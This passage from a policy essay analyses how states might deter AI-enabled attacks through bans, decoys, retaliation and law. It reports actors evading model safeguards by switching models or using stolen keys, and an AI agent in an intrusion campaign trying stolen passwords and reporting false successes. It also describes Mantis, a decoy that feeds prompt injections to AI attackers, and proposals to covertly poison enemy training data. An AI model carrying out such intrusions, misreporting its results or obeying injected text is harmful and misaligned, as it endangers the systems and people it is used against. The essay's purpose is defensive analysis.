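For harder tasks, restrictions can matter more. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable but gave up because the model's safeguards were spoiling the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. The safeguards on Fable worked, but they also moved some of the problem to other models. A restriction that only one company adopts sets an attacker back by the difference between that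 company's model and the next best one available.

Distillation also makes capability less dependent on chips, since a developer can obtain some of a leading model's skill without repeating all the work that produced it. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. These accusations come from a competitor, though one with direct access to the traffic.

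Companies can ask suspicious users to prove their identity, and offer sensitive capabilities only to people they have vetted. Both are harder to evade than a ban, which a user can get around with a new email address. But they inconvenience honest users, including researchers in countries the company doesn't serve, and they fail if an attacker takes over the account of someone who has passed the check.

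### False data and decoys

A defender can also add false information instead of withholding real information. If an enemy collects ship positions and can't tell that half of them are false, p falls by about half. In the example above, that reduces the gain by 25. The gain may fall further, since an enemy who fires at a false position also loses the missile.

False public data can hurt the side that plants it. Invented transponder signals could cause a collision or mislead allies. If a navy publishes many false reports about its ships online, its own AI may repeat those reports. The navy would need a private record of every false report, and would have to share that record with its allies without letting it leak.

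Decoys inside a computer network avoid most of these problems because nobody outside has a reason to look at them. A defender can set up fake servers, files and passwords that no honest user would touch. An intruder who tries one sets off an alarm, and few of those alarms will be false, which largely avoids the base-rate problem described earlier.

Suppose a network has 10 real servers and 10 decoys that look the same, and an intruder needs to examine three real ones. The chance of choosing three real servers in a row is

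10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.105, or about 11%.

In the other 89% of cases, the intruder touches a decoy first. If the defenders respond at once, they also prevent further tries, which appears very valuable based on the table above.

AI intruders may be especially vulnerable to decoys. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude systematically tried stolen passwords on every system it could find, and a fake password among them would probably have exposed the intrusion. It also reported false successes, which suggests that it judged its finds poorly. Planted files could give the operators more to check, though Anthropic did not report that any targets used decoys.

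*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a decoy system for AI attackers that runs fake services that look easy to break into. When an AI agent connects, the service's reply contains a prompt injection aimed at the attacker's model. The injected instructions can keep the agent busy exploring useless files or lead it to expose the attacker's own computer. The researchers reported that Mantis was over 95% effective against automated attacks in their experiments.

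That figure is encouraging, but it comes from test machines and from 2024 AI agents that nobody had built to resist this defence. As with defences for image models, an attacker who knows about the trick can adapt, perhaps by having a second model remove suspicious instructions before the first one reads them. Developers also, for good reasons, are trying to make models ignore such instructions, and each improvement would weaken Mantis. The simpler decoys don't have this weakness, because a fake password raises an alarm even if the model that tries it can't be manipulated. The version of Mantis that gains access to the attacker's computer is a counter-attack and carries its own legal risks.

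Wasting an AI's time also does little harm to the attacker. If an agent spends all night in a maze of fake files, the attacker, or the owner of a stolen account, pays for some computing. A human team would lose much more from a wasted night. Decoys therefore work mainly by lowering p, and they raise C only slightly unless they also take up the time of the people who check the results.

### Stolen access and open models

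The main objection to bans and access limits is that they cost little to evade, and the evidence for this is strong. Thieves steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and sell them to others. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Someone using a stolen key gets free computing, and the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner.

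An attacker can also use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its internal numbers so that anyone can download and run it. No company can stop this use by closing an account. Someone in Yemen who used Claude to develop software for guided weapons had already built simulation tools that worked offline. In Mali, a contractor used Claude to help design a surveillance platform that ran on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design but didn't shut down the platform.

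How much an attacker loses by switching depends on the task. AISI had earlier found that open-weight models had narrowed the 6-to-10-month gap it measured in 2025, but warned that they might not match the latest jumps. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a later AISI comparison that put the gap at about four months on narrow hacking tasks and about seven on simulated networks. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because it rests on fewer scenarios. Open models were also much cheaper to use, so switching may even lower C.

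Anthropic's photo test suggests a similar picture. Models had to work out where a photograph was taken without searching the web:

| Model | Median error | Photos placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |

An attacker choosing a target cares more about how many photos a model places precisely than about its typical error. Kimi K3, an open model, placed about 70% as many photos precisely as Mythos Preview, though its typical error was ten times as large. In the decision rule, a drop in p from 0.237 to 0.167 with B = 100 would reduce the gain by 7.

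One reply is that even a lead of a few months can matter. The war with Iran entered its seventh month in September, so a lead of four to seven months could cover most of a war that long. But the lead helps only with tasks that the older models can't do, and they can already collect captions and transponder data.

Another reply is that evasion takes effort and money. Stolen keys stop working when their owners notice, fraudulent accounts need constant replacement, and an attacker who runs an open model needs hardware and skilled staff. Zhipu's retreat from Fable shows that even a capable company will give up a route that becomes too troublesome. This argument is strong for amateurs and small groups but weaker for a state, which can afford all of these things and may need to pay for them only once.

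Bans also give defenders a reason to investigate, and investigations reveal what an enemy is looking for. This helps only while attackers keep using models that a company can monitor. The naval handbooks, for example, came to light only because the user chose Claude. If bans become so effective that serious attackers move to open models on their own computers, companies will no longer be able to monitor them.

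The best response is to put more effort into measures that work against any model. An open-weight model can't find a ship's position in a caption that the navy never published, and it can still try a fake password planted by defenders. Bans and access limits are worth having because they take relatively little effort and stop some less determined users, but I don't expect them to deter a government.

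Even the better measures may not deter a state at war. If hitting a warship is worth 1,000 to it instead of 100, and an attempt still costs 5, the attack is worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeds 0.5%. Few defences can keep the chance that low, so deterrence then depends on the last term in the rule, the threat of punishment.

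## Threatening retaliation: attribution, escalation and law

A threat of punishment can deter an attack even if the attack is likely to succeed. The punishment need not involve computers. A government might answer a corrupted targeting database with sanctions, a cyber operation or a missile strike. The argument for relying on such threats goes like this:

1. The victim will notice the attack.
2. The victim will be able to tell the attack apart from a malfunction.
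3. The victim will trace the attack to a particular state.
4. That state believes, before it attacks, that the victim will respond.
5. Responding will not cost the victim more than the attack did.

Therefore, the threat will deter the attack.

Each premise is plausible for some attacks and doubtful for others. Even if all five hold, the penalty has to be large enough.

### How large the penalty has to be

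The attacker in the earlier example expected a net gain of 45 from an attack worth 100 if it succeeded. If the chance of punishment is 20%, the penalty must exceed 45/0.2, or 225, to cancel that gain. This is more than twice the value of a successful attack.

A 20% chance isn't especially pessimistic. Suppose the victim has an 80% chance of noticing the attack, then a 70% chance of recognising it as deliberate, a 60% chance of tracing it to the right state, and a 60% chance of deciding to respond. Multiplying these gives

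0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.20.

Four in five attackers go unpunished, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. If better investigators could trace the attack 90% of the time, the overall chance of punishment would rise to 30% and the necessary penalty would fall to about 150.

Trying again helps an attacker less against a threat of retaliation than against a technical defence. If every attempt carries the same 20% risk of a penalty, an attacker who keeps trying until one succeeds also faces the penalty more often, and a penalty of 225 is still enough to cancel the gain.

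Punishing the wrong state weakens deterrence. Suppose an attack is worth 45 units to a state, and attackers are punished 20% of the time. If a state that does nothing still has a 5% chance of being blamed and punished, attacking raises its risk by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 300 units to deter it. A government could lower its standard of proof and punish 30% of attackers, but if it then also punished innocent states 15% of the time, the difference would still be 15 points and it would deter no additional states.

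### Noticing an attack and ruling out a malfunction

The Iranian missiles and drones that hit data centres in the Gulf were impossible to overlook, but many attacks on the data itself work only while the victim doesn't notice them.

The experts the Atlantic Council consulted for its study of NATO and AI thought the most likely actions against military AI were blinding surveillance sensors, spreading misinformation that confuses algorithms, damaging undersea cables, and spying in suppliers' laboratories. Operators would probably notice a cut cable or a blinded sensor within minutes, but they might not notice misinformation or a spy for months. A threat of punishment could therefore push an enemy towards the hidden attacks.

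People can notice a failure without knowing its cause, as the false report on the Chinese ship's cargo showed. One of the main findings of RAND's September study on attacks against military AI is that malfunctions are hard to tell from attacks.

A government can spend months examining logs and saved copies of a model before it imposes sanctions, while a commander has to decide within minutes whether to trust a report about a truck. The extra time helps only if the evidence survives. On a battlefield it often won't, because the computer that made the error may have been inside a drone that crashed behind enemy lines.

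An attacker can also admit to an attack but claim it was unintended. The Atlantic Council study predicts that states will describe AI-enabled attacks as an "accident" or a "loss of control", and advises NATO not to move its red lines in response. If the excuse worked, every attacker would use it. But some of these accidents will be real, so ignoring the excuse means punishing a few states that meant no harm.

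### Tracing an attack to a state

AI can make an attacker easier to identify. Anthropic could link the naval targeting handbooks to Iran partly because it could see the user's requests. That advantage disappears if the attacker uses an open-weight model or a stolen key.

AI also increases the number of possible suspects. If only five states could carry out a certain attack, investigators would start with a short list. RAND warns that as the technology spreads, non-state groups can also attack AI systems, which complicates attribution further. The skill shown in an attack is then weak evidence that a state was responsible.

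During a war, the enemy is usually the obvious suspect. If American data goes wrong in the middle of a campaign against Iran, investigators will reasonably suspect Iran first. Another state that wanted to prolong the war, or to study how American systems fail, could therefore corrupt the data and expect Iran to get the blame.

A government may also be sure who was responsible but unable to convince anyone else. Publishing an intercepted conversation would show allies who did it, but the enemy would then learn which line was being monitored and stop using it. This is a reason to adopt RAND's recommendation that allies routinely share information on incidents and attribution, because officials who have compared evidence before are more likely to trust each other's conclusions in a crisis.

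### Whether the attacker believes the threat

The United States now openly threatens punishment. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026) reports that the administration released a seven-page cyber strategy with six priorities on 6 March. Under the heading "Shape Adversary Behavior", the White House (2026) promises to "use all instruments of national power to raise the costs for their aggression". According to Washington Technology's *Trump’s new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026), the administration also wants to work with allies to "create real risk" for adversaries. The law firm Sidley notes that the government does not intend to limit its responses to cyberspace.

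The threat is stronger if retaliation is not limited to cyber operations. A state with well-defended networks may not fear a cyber operation, but it may still fear sanctions or an air strike.

Some evidence suggests that the government is serious about retaliating. SecureWorld's *Trump Administration Issues National Cyber Strategy, Targets Cybercrime* notes that the strategy cites the operations against Iran's nuclear infrastructure and the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro as demonstrations of American cyber power. But both cases involved much weaker opponents, so they don't show what Washington would do to Russia or China, which could retaliate on a similar scale.

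According to a critique in The Cipher Brief (2026), the strategy does not even name Russia or China, though both have repeatedly targeted American critical infrastructure "without a meaningful response". One example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to prepare for attacks on infrastructure inside the United States. James Lewis of CSIS, one of several experts in RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), also regrets the missing names, and adds that the strategy makes no agency responsible for the actions it calls for.

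Naming adversaries matters less than the record of past responses. If an attacker concludes from that record that the United States responds to only 5% of the attacks it traces, instead of 60%, the overall chance of punishment falls from 20% to 1.7%, and the penalty would have to exceed about 2,700 to deter the attack.

Washington may have responded in secret. If so, the state that suffered the response may have learned from it, but a secret response can't warn anyone else.

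An attack on AI can also weaken the threat of retaliation. RAND found that British defence becomes less credible to adversaries and allies if its AI systems are vulnerable, or if others merely think they are. An enemy that believes it can corrupt the software a force uses to find targets may doubt that the force could retaliate effectively.

### What a response would cost

Punishment can't undo the damage from an attack. Suppose corrupted data has done a country 100 units of harm. Retaliating would do it 30 units of harm, with a 10% chance of starting an escalation that would do 1,000. The expected harm from retaliating is 30 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 130 units, which is more than the attack did.

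The government might still retaliate to protect its reputation. In this example, retaliating makes sense if it prevents more than 1.3 similar attacks on average. But the attacker can estimate this too, and it won't believe the threat if it thinks the government would rather not retaliate.

Milder responses carry less risk of escalation but impose a smaller penalty. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, mainly because they depend on scarce experts. If that's right, a cyber operation alone would often have been too weak a punishment to deter a determined state. Sulmeyer expects AI to ease the shortage. That would make cyber retaliation more frightening, but it would help attackers just as much.

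The law also limits how a state can respond. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and a corrupted dataset that has hurt nobody probably doesn't count as one. The harshest punishments are therefore easiest to justify after attacks with physical effects, which are also the easiest to notice.

### Two studies of escalation

Two studies from 2026 examine how attacks on military AI could lead to a wider conflict. RAND's study, commissioned by the British Foreign Office and published on 29 September, analyses five scenarios. The Atlantic Council's study, funded by NATO's chief scientist, came out in March.

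For the Atlantic Council study, Dominika Kunertova reviewed published documents and interviewed experts. Policy experts and scholars then tested her assumptions at a closed workshop in Washington. She then sorted possible futures by whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage and whether it makes their adversaries feel more threatened. She thinks the most plausible future is one in which AI gives an advantage without alarming adversaries much, and the most dangerous is one in which it gives an advantage and makes adversaries feel more threatened.

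The workshop participants considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a large swarm of AI-enabled drones, and ranked seven responses by how likely they were to escalate the conflict:

- Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, came first, often together.
- Conventional strikes, cyberattacks and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, came next.
- Economic sanctions seemed useful only in the medium term.
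- A nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse was the most escalatory option, and participants agreed that its use over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

They concluded that how escalatory an attack is depends on the target, the physical damage and the casualties, and that using AI does not in itself make it more escalatory.

This ranking is weak evidence about corrupted data. A drone swarm is visible and fairly clearly an attack, so the participants didn't have to detect it or rule out a malfunction. People at a workshop may also choose more calmly than ministers in a crisis.

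The two studies agree that accidents and attacks are hard to tell apart, that this makes miscalculation more likely, and that armed forces need fallback systems. They differ mainly on three points:

| | RAND | Atlantic Council |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the change? | Attacks on AI may give the attacker an advantage over the defender | The vulnerabilities are not new in kind, but the consequences are greater |
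| What is the nuclear risk? | An attack on conventional forces may accidentally hit nuclear command systems | AI does not make deliberate use of a nuclear weapon more likely |
| Should red lines be public? | Develop clear ones, and channels for talking to adversaries | Agree on thresholds within NATO, but keep the details from adversaries |

The disagreement about how serious the change is may be smaller than it looks, since an old kind of attack can still become cheaper or do more damage. Attackers may have the advantage because, according to the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems*, attacking an AI system often takes less expertise and money than building one, and making the system more resilient often reduces its performance. But Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks designed to hide objects from AI were impractical in the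 field. RAND's claim is therefore more convincing for planted documents, which cost little to write, than for patterns painted on vehicles.

The nuclear findings are compatible because they concern different events. RAND worries about systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. For example, an attacker might hide aircraft by corrupting data from a radar that also warns of nuclear missiles. The victim may conclude that someone is blinding it before a nuclear strike. This can happen before anyone has chosen to use a nuclear weapon, so the finding that AI makes that choice no more likely does little to address RAND's concern.

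Whether to set clear red lines is disputed. With a clear line, an adversary knows what to avoid but also how much it can get away with, and the government is committed to respond. That commitment is a problem when data may have been corrupted, because a government that had promised to punish any interference with its targeting systems might have to act before it knew whether there had been any. Vague threats avoid this problem, but an adversary may misjudge what would provoke retaliation.

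A state would probably do best to publish red lines for effects, such as deaths or the loss of nuclear early warning, and to stay vague about lesser interference. The communication channels RAND recommends seem worth having either way. They give an innocent state a chance to explain itself before it is attacked, even though a guilty state can lie over a hotline.

### Sanctions and indictments

Sanctions and criminal charges carry less risk of escalation than a military response. The US strategy, as quoted by longform.social, includes a promise to "pursue hackers and spies, and sanction lawless foreign hacking companies", and to expose online espionage publicly.

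Indictments and targeted sanctions are hardest on the people and companies they name. An indicted hacker may never be able to travel safely to a country that would extradite them, and a sanctioned company may lose its foreign bank accounts and suppliers. But the state that hired them can hire others, so the penalty for the state itself may be small. Sanctions on a whole economy can be much more severe, but they also hurt the countries that impose them, and a state already under heavy sanctions has less left to lose.

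It is also hard to tell whether such measures work. Suppose investigators detected 20 attacks in the year before some sanctions and 12 in the year after, an apparent 40% reduction. If the attackers also became better at hiding, so that investigators detected 30% of attacks instead of 50%, the true number was 40 in both years. AI makes this explanation more plausible because it helps attackers evade detection. A fall in detected attacks is therefore weak evidence of deterrence unless investigators' ability to detect them stayed the same.

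### Disrupting attackers continuously

Some American strategists think deterrence is the wrong aim in cyberspace. Since 2018, US strategy has included "persistent engagement", which means operating continuously in and around adversaries' networks to disrupt their activities. Erica Lonergan explains in the RUSI collection that advocates of this approach want the United States to use cyber operations to gain an advantage, whether or not the adversary changes its behaviour.

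| | Classical deterrence | Persistent engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Persuade the adversary not to attack | Make its attacks fail |
| When the defender acts | After an attack | Before and during attacks |
| What the defender must know | Which state to punish | Which computers and tools the attacker uses |
| Does the adversary have to believe a threat? | Yes | No |
| Sign of success | The adversary doesn't try | It keeps trying but achieves less |

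Persistent engagement doesn't depend on several of the weak premises behind the argument for punishment. For example, an operator can shut down a server that is sending out malicious software without proving which government rented it.

The two approaches can also support each other. In the earlier example, halving the attacker's chance of success and doubling its cost cut the expected gain from 45 to 15. If constant disruption achieved that, the penalty needed to deter an attack, at a 20% chance of punishment, would fall from 225 to 75.

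However, the defender has to keep paying for these operations, and they only reach attackers whose computers the defender can get into, so they would do little against someone running an open model on a computer with no internet connection. They also carry their own risk of escalation, because a state that finds American software in its networks can't easily tell whether it is there to stop hackers or to prepare for war. Lonergan sees a growing consensus in Washington that the United States should worry less about this risk. She doesn't cite evidence that the worry was mistaken, and RAND's concern about nuclear command systems is a reason to keep worrying.

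Lonergan thinks the 2026 strategy leaves unclear how deterrence and disruption relate. Its promise to shape adversaries' behaviour implies deterrence, while its promise to "detect, confront, and defeat" them implies disruption.

The White House also wants to encourage private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. Lewis thinks this might work against criminals but not against states. When the Obama administration's Justice Department identified a way to approve such operations, companies were afraid to use it. Another contributor, Gareth Mott, notes that American law restricts breaking into a computer without authorisation, even to stop an attack. A company that made a mistake could also draw its government into an unintended dispute.

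### Poisoning an enemy's training data

Some writers want the United States to corrupt its adversaries' data too. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that American agencies secretly poison the data used to train Chinese and Russian military models, ideally well before a war. An enemy drone might then misidentify American vehicles.

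Conti would do this as a covert action under Title 50 of the US Code. The law defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without openly acknowledging the American role. A covert action requires a formal presidential finding and notification of Congress. An intelligence agency could lead the operation with technical help from the Pentagon, a division of labour that Conti compares to the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden.

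The law of war doesn't bind such an operation in peacetime, but Conti wants planners to follow three of its principles anyway:

- **Distinction.** They should corrupt only military systems, such as a model that recognises vehicles in surveillance pictures, and avoid those that support civilian infrastructure.
- **Proportionality.** The poison should take effect only in clearly defined military situations, so that it doesn't cause excessive harm to civilians.
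- **Necessity.** The operation should bring a concrete military advantage. Conti is careful here, claiming only that poisoning may make misidentification statistically more likely.

His main argument is that poisoning data is relatively cheap, while finding and removing the poisoned data costs an enemy a great deal. Even a suspicion of poisoning might make commanders distrust their software and go back to slower human analysis.

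This is a case for cost imposition, and perhaps denial, but not for punishment. A covert operation can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about the poison, and if the United States admitted to the operation, the enemy would start looking for the poison.

Conti acknowledges that an enemy may also keep using a corrupted model. A model that mistakes tanks for buses may also mistake buses for tanks. If it then killed civilians, the enemy could blame the United States, and might be partly right. Conti proposes limiting the circumstances in which the poison works. To do that, the poisoners would have to predict how a model they can't test will behave after its developers add more data and retrain it.

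He also warns that others can do the same to the United States, which is particularly exposed because its military uses open-source, commercial and foreign data. American poisoning could still be useful, since adversaries may do it anyway, but doing it openly would make it harder for the United States to argue that poisoning deserves punishment. NATO hasn't settled the matter either, and the Atlantic Council study leaves open whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation.

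The most serious objection is that civilians often use the same data. In the article that Homeland Security Newswire carried, Bresnick and Probasco warn that a military trying only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation. Suppose an agency falsifies water depths in a commercial chart collection to mislead an enemy navy's planning software. A ferry using the same charts could run aground. Conti's rule against targeting civilian systems wouldn't clearly prevent this, because the navy's software is a military target and the charts have both military and civilian users.

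### Is data an "object"?

Once a war has begun, the law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects. Whether this protects the charts depends on whether data is an "object" and whether falsifying it is an "attack". Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted what states have said on both matters:

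| Issue | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Undecided or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an attack require physical harm, or is disabling something enough? | 6 states require physical harm | 12 states say disabling can be enough | 6 |
| Is data an object? | 2 states say no | 7 states say yes | 2 |

Most states have taken no position on either.

The disagreement over attacks comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which defines an attack as an "act of violence". On the narrow reading, this means an act that can be expected to kill, injure or cause physical damage. On the broad reading, an operation that makes a power station's computers unusable is also an attack, even if it causes no physical damage.

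Israel and Denmark hold that data is not an object, because the word has traditionally meant something people can see and touch. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* reports that most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, an influential study of the law on cyber warfare, also thought data falls outside the word's ordinary meaning. But Israel and Denmark accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it will foreseeably harm people or physical things. For example, falsifying a hospital's records of blood types could kill patients.

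France, Germany and Costa Rica are among the states that count data as an object. Mačák argues for the same reading in *Military Objectives 2.0*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the matter as unresolved, but it has argued that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would defeat the law's purpose. Its examples include medical files, tax records, bank accounts and voter lists.

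The broad reading fits the law's purpose better. Burning a town's paper land register destroys a civilian object, and it would be odd if the register lost its protection when the town scanned it and threw away the paper. The obvious objection is that deleting one civilian email would then also be an attack. The ICRC's focus on essential data largely avoids this problem, but the treaty's text has no definition of essential data.

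Biggio and Kastelic illustrate the difference with two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing social security data. Malicious software aimed at the power grid is expected to start fires in both. The fires would make this an attack on either reading. The narrow reading treats only the buildings and computers as objects, while the broad reading includes the data, so commanders judging whether the attack is proportionate should count the loss of the social security records as civilian harm in its own right. If the software only deleted the records, the operation might not count as an attack on the narrow reading.

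The dispute matters less for purely military data. If an army corrupts the pictures that train an enemy's tank detector, the pictures have no protection on the narrow reading and are a lawful military target on the broad one. The dispute matters most for shared data such as the nautical charts. On the broad reading, the charts might become a military target because a navy uses them, but the attacker would have to weigh the harm to other users. On the narrow reading, the attacker has that duty only if falsifying the charts will foreseeably cause physical harm, such as a shipwreck, and not if it will cause only economic losses.

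Adding false data is harder to classify than changing or deleting data. A state that posts a thousand invented ship reports online does not alter anyone else's files. The reports resemble decoys or false radio messages, which the law of war has long permitted, but they may mislead a civilian shipping company as well as a navy.

The ICRC raised the protection of civilian data again at the United Nations in July, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026). Biggio and Kastelic recommend that more states publish their views and share legal analyses of real incidents, which would help deterrence as well as civilians. A state that thinks tax records are not legally an object may consider it lawful to erase an enemy's. It may then see the enemy's retaliation as unprovoked aggression and respond in turn.
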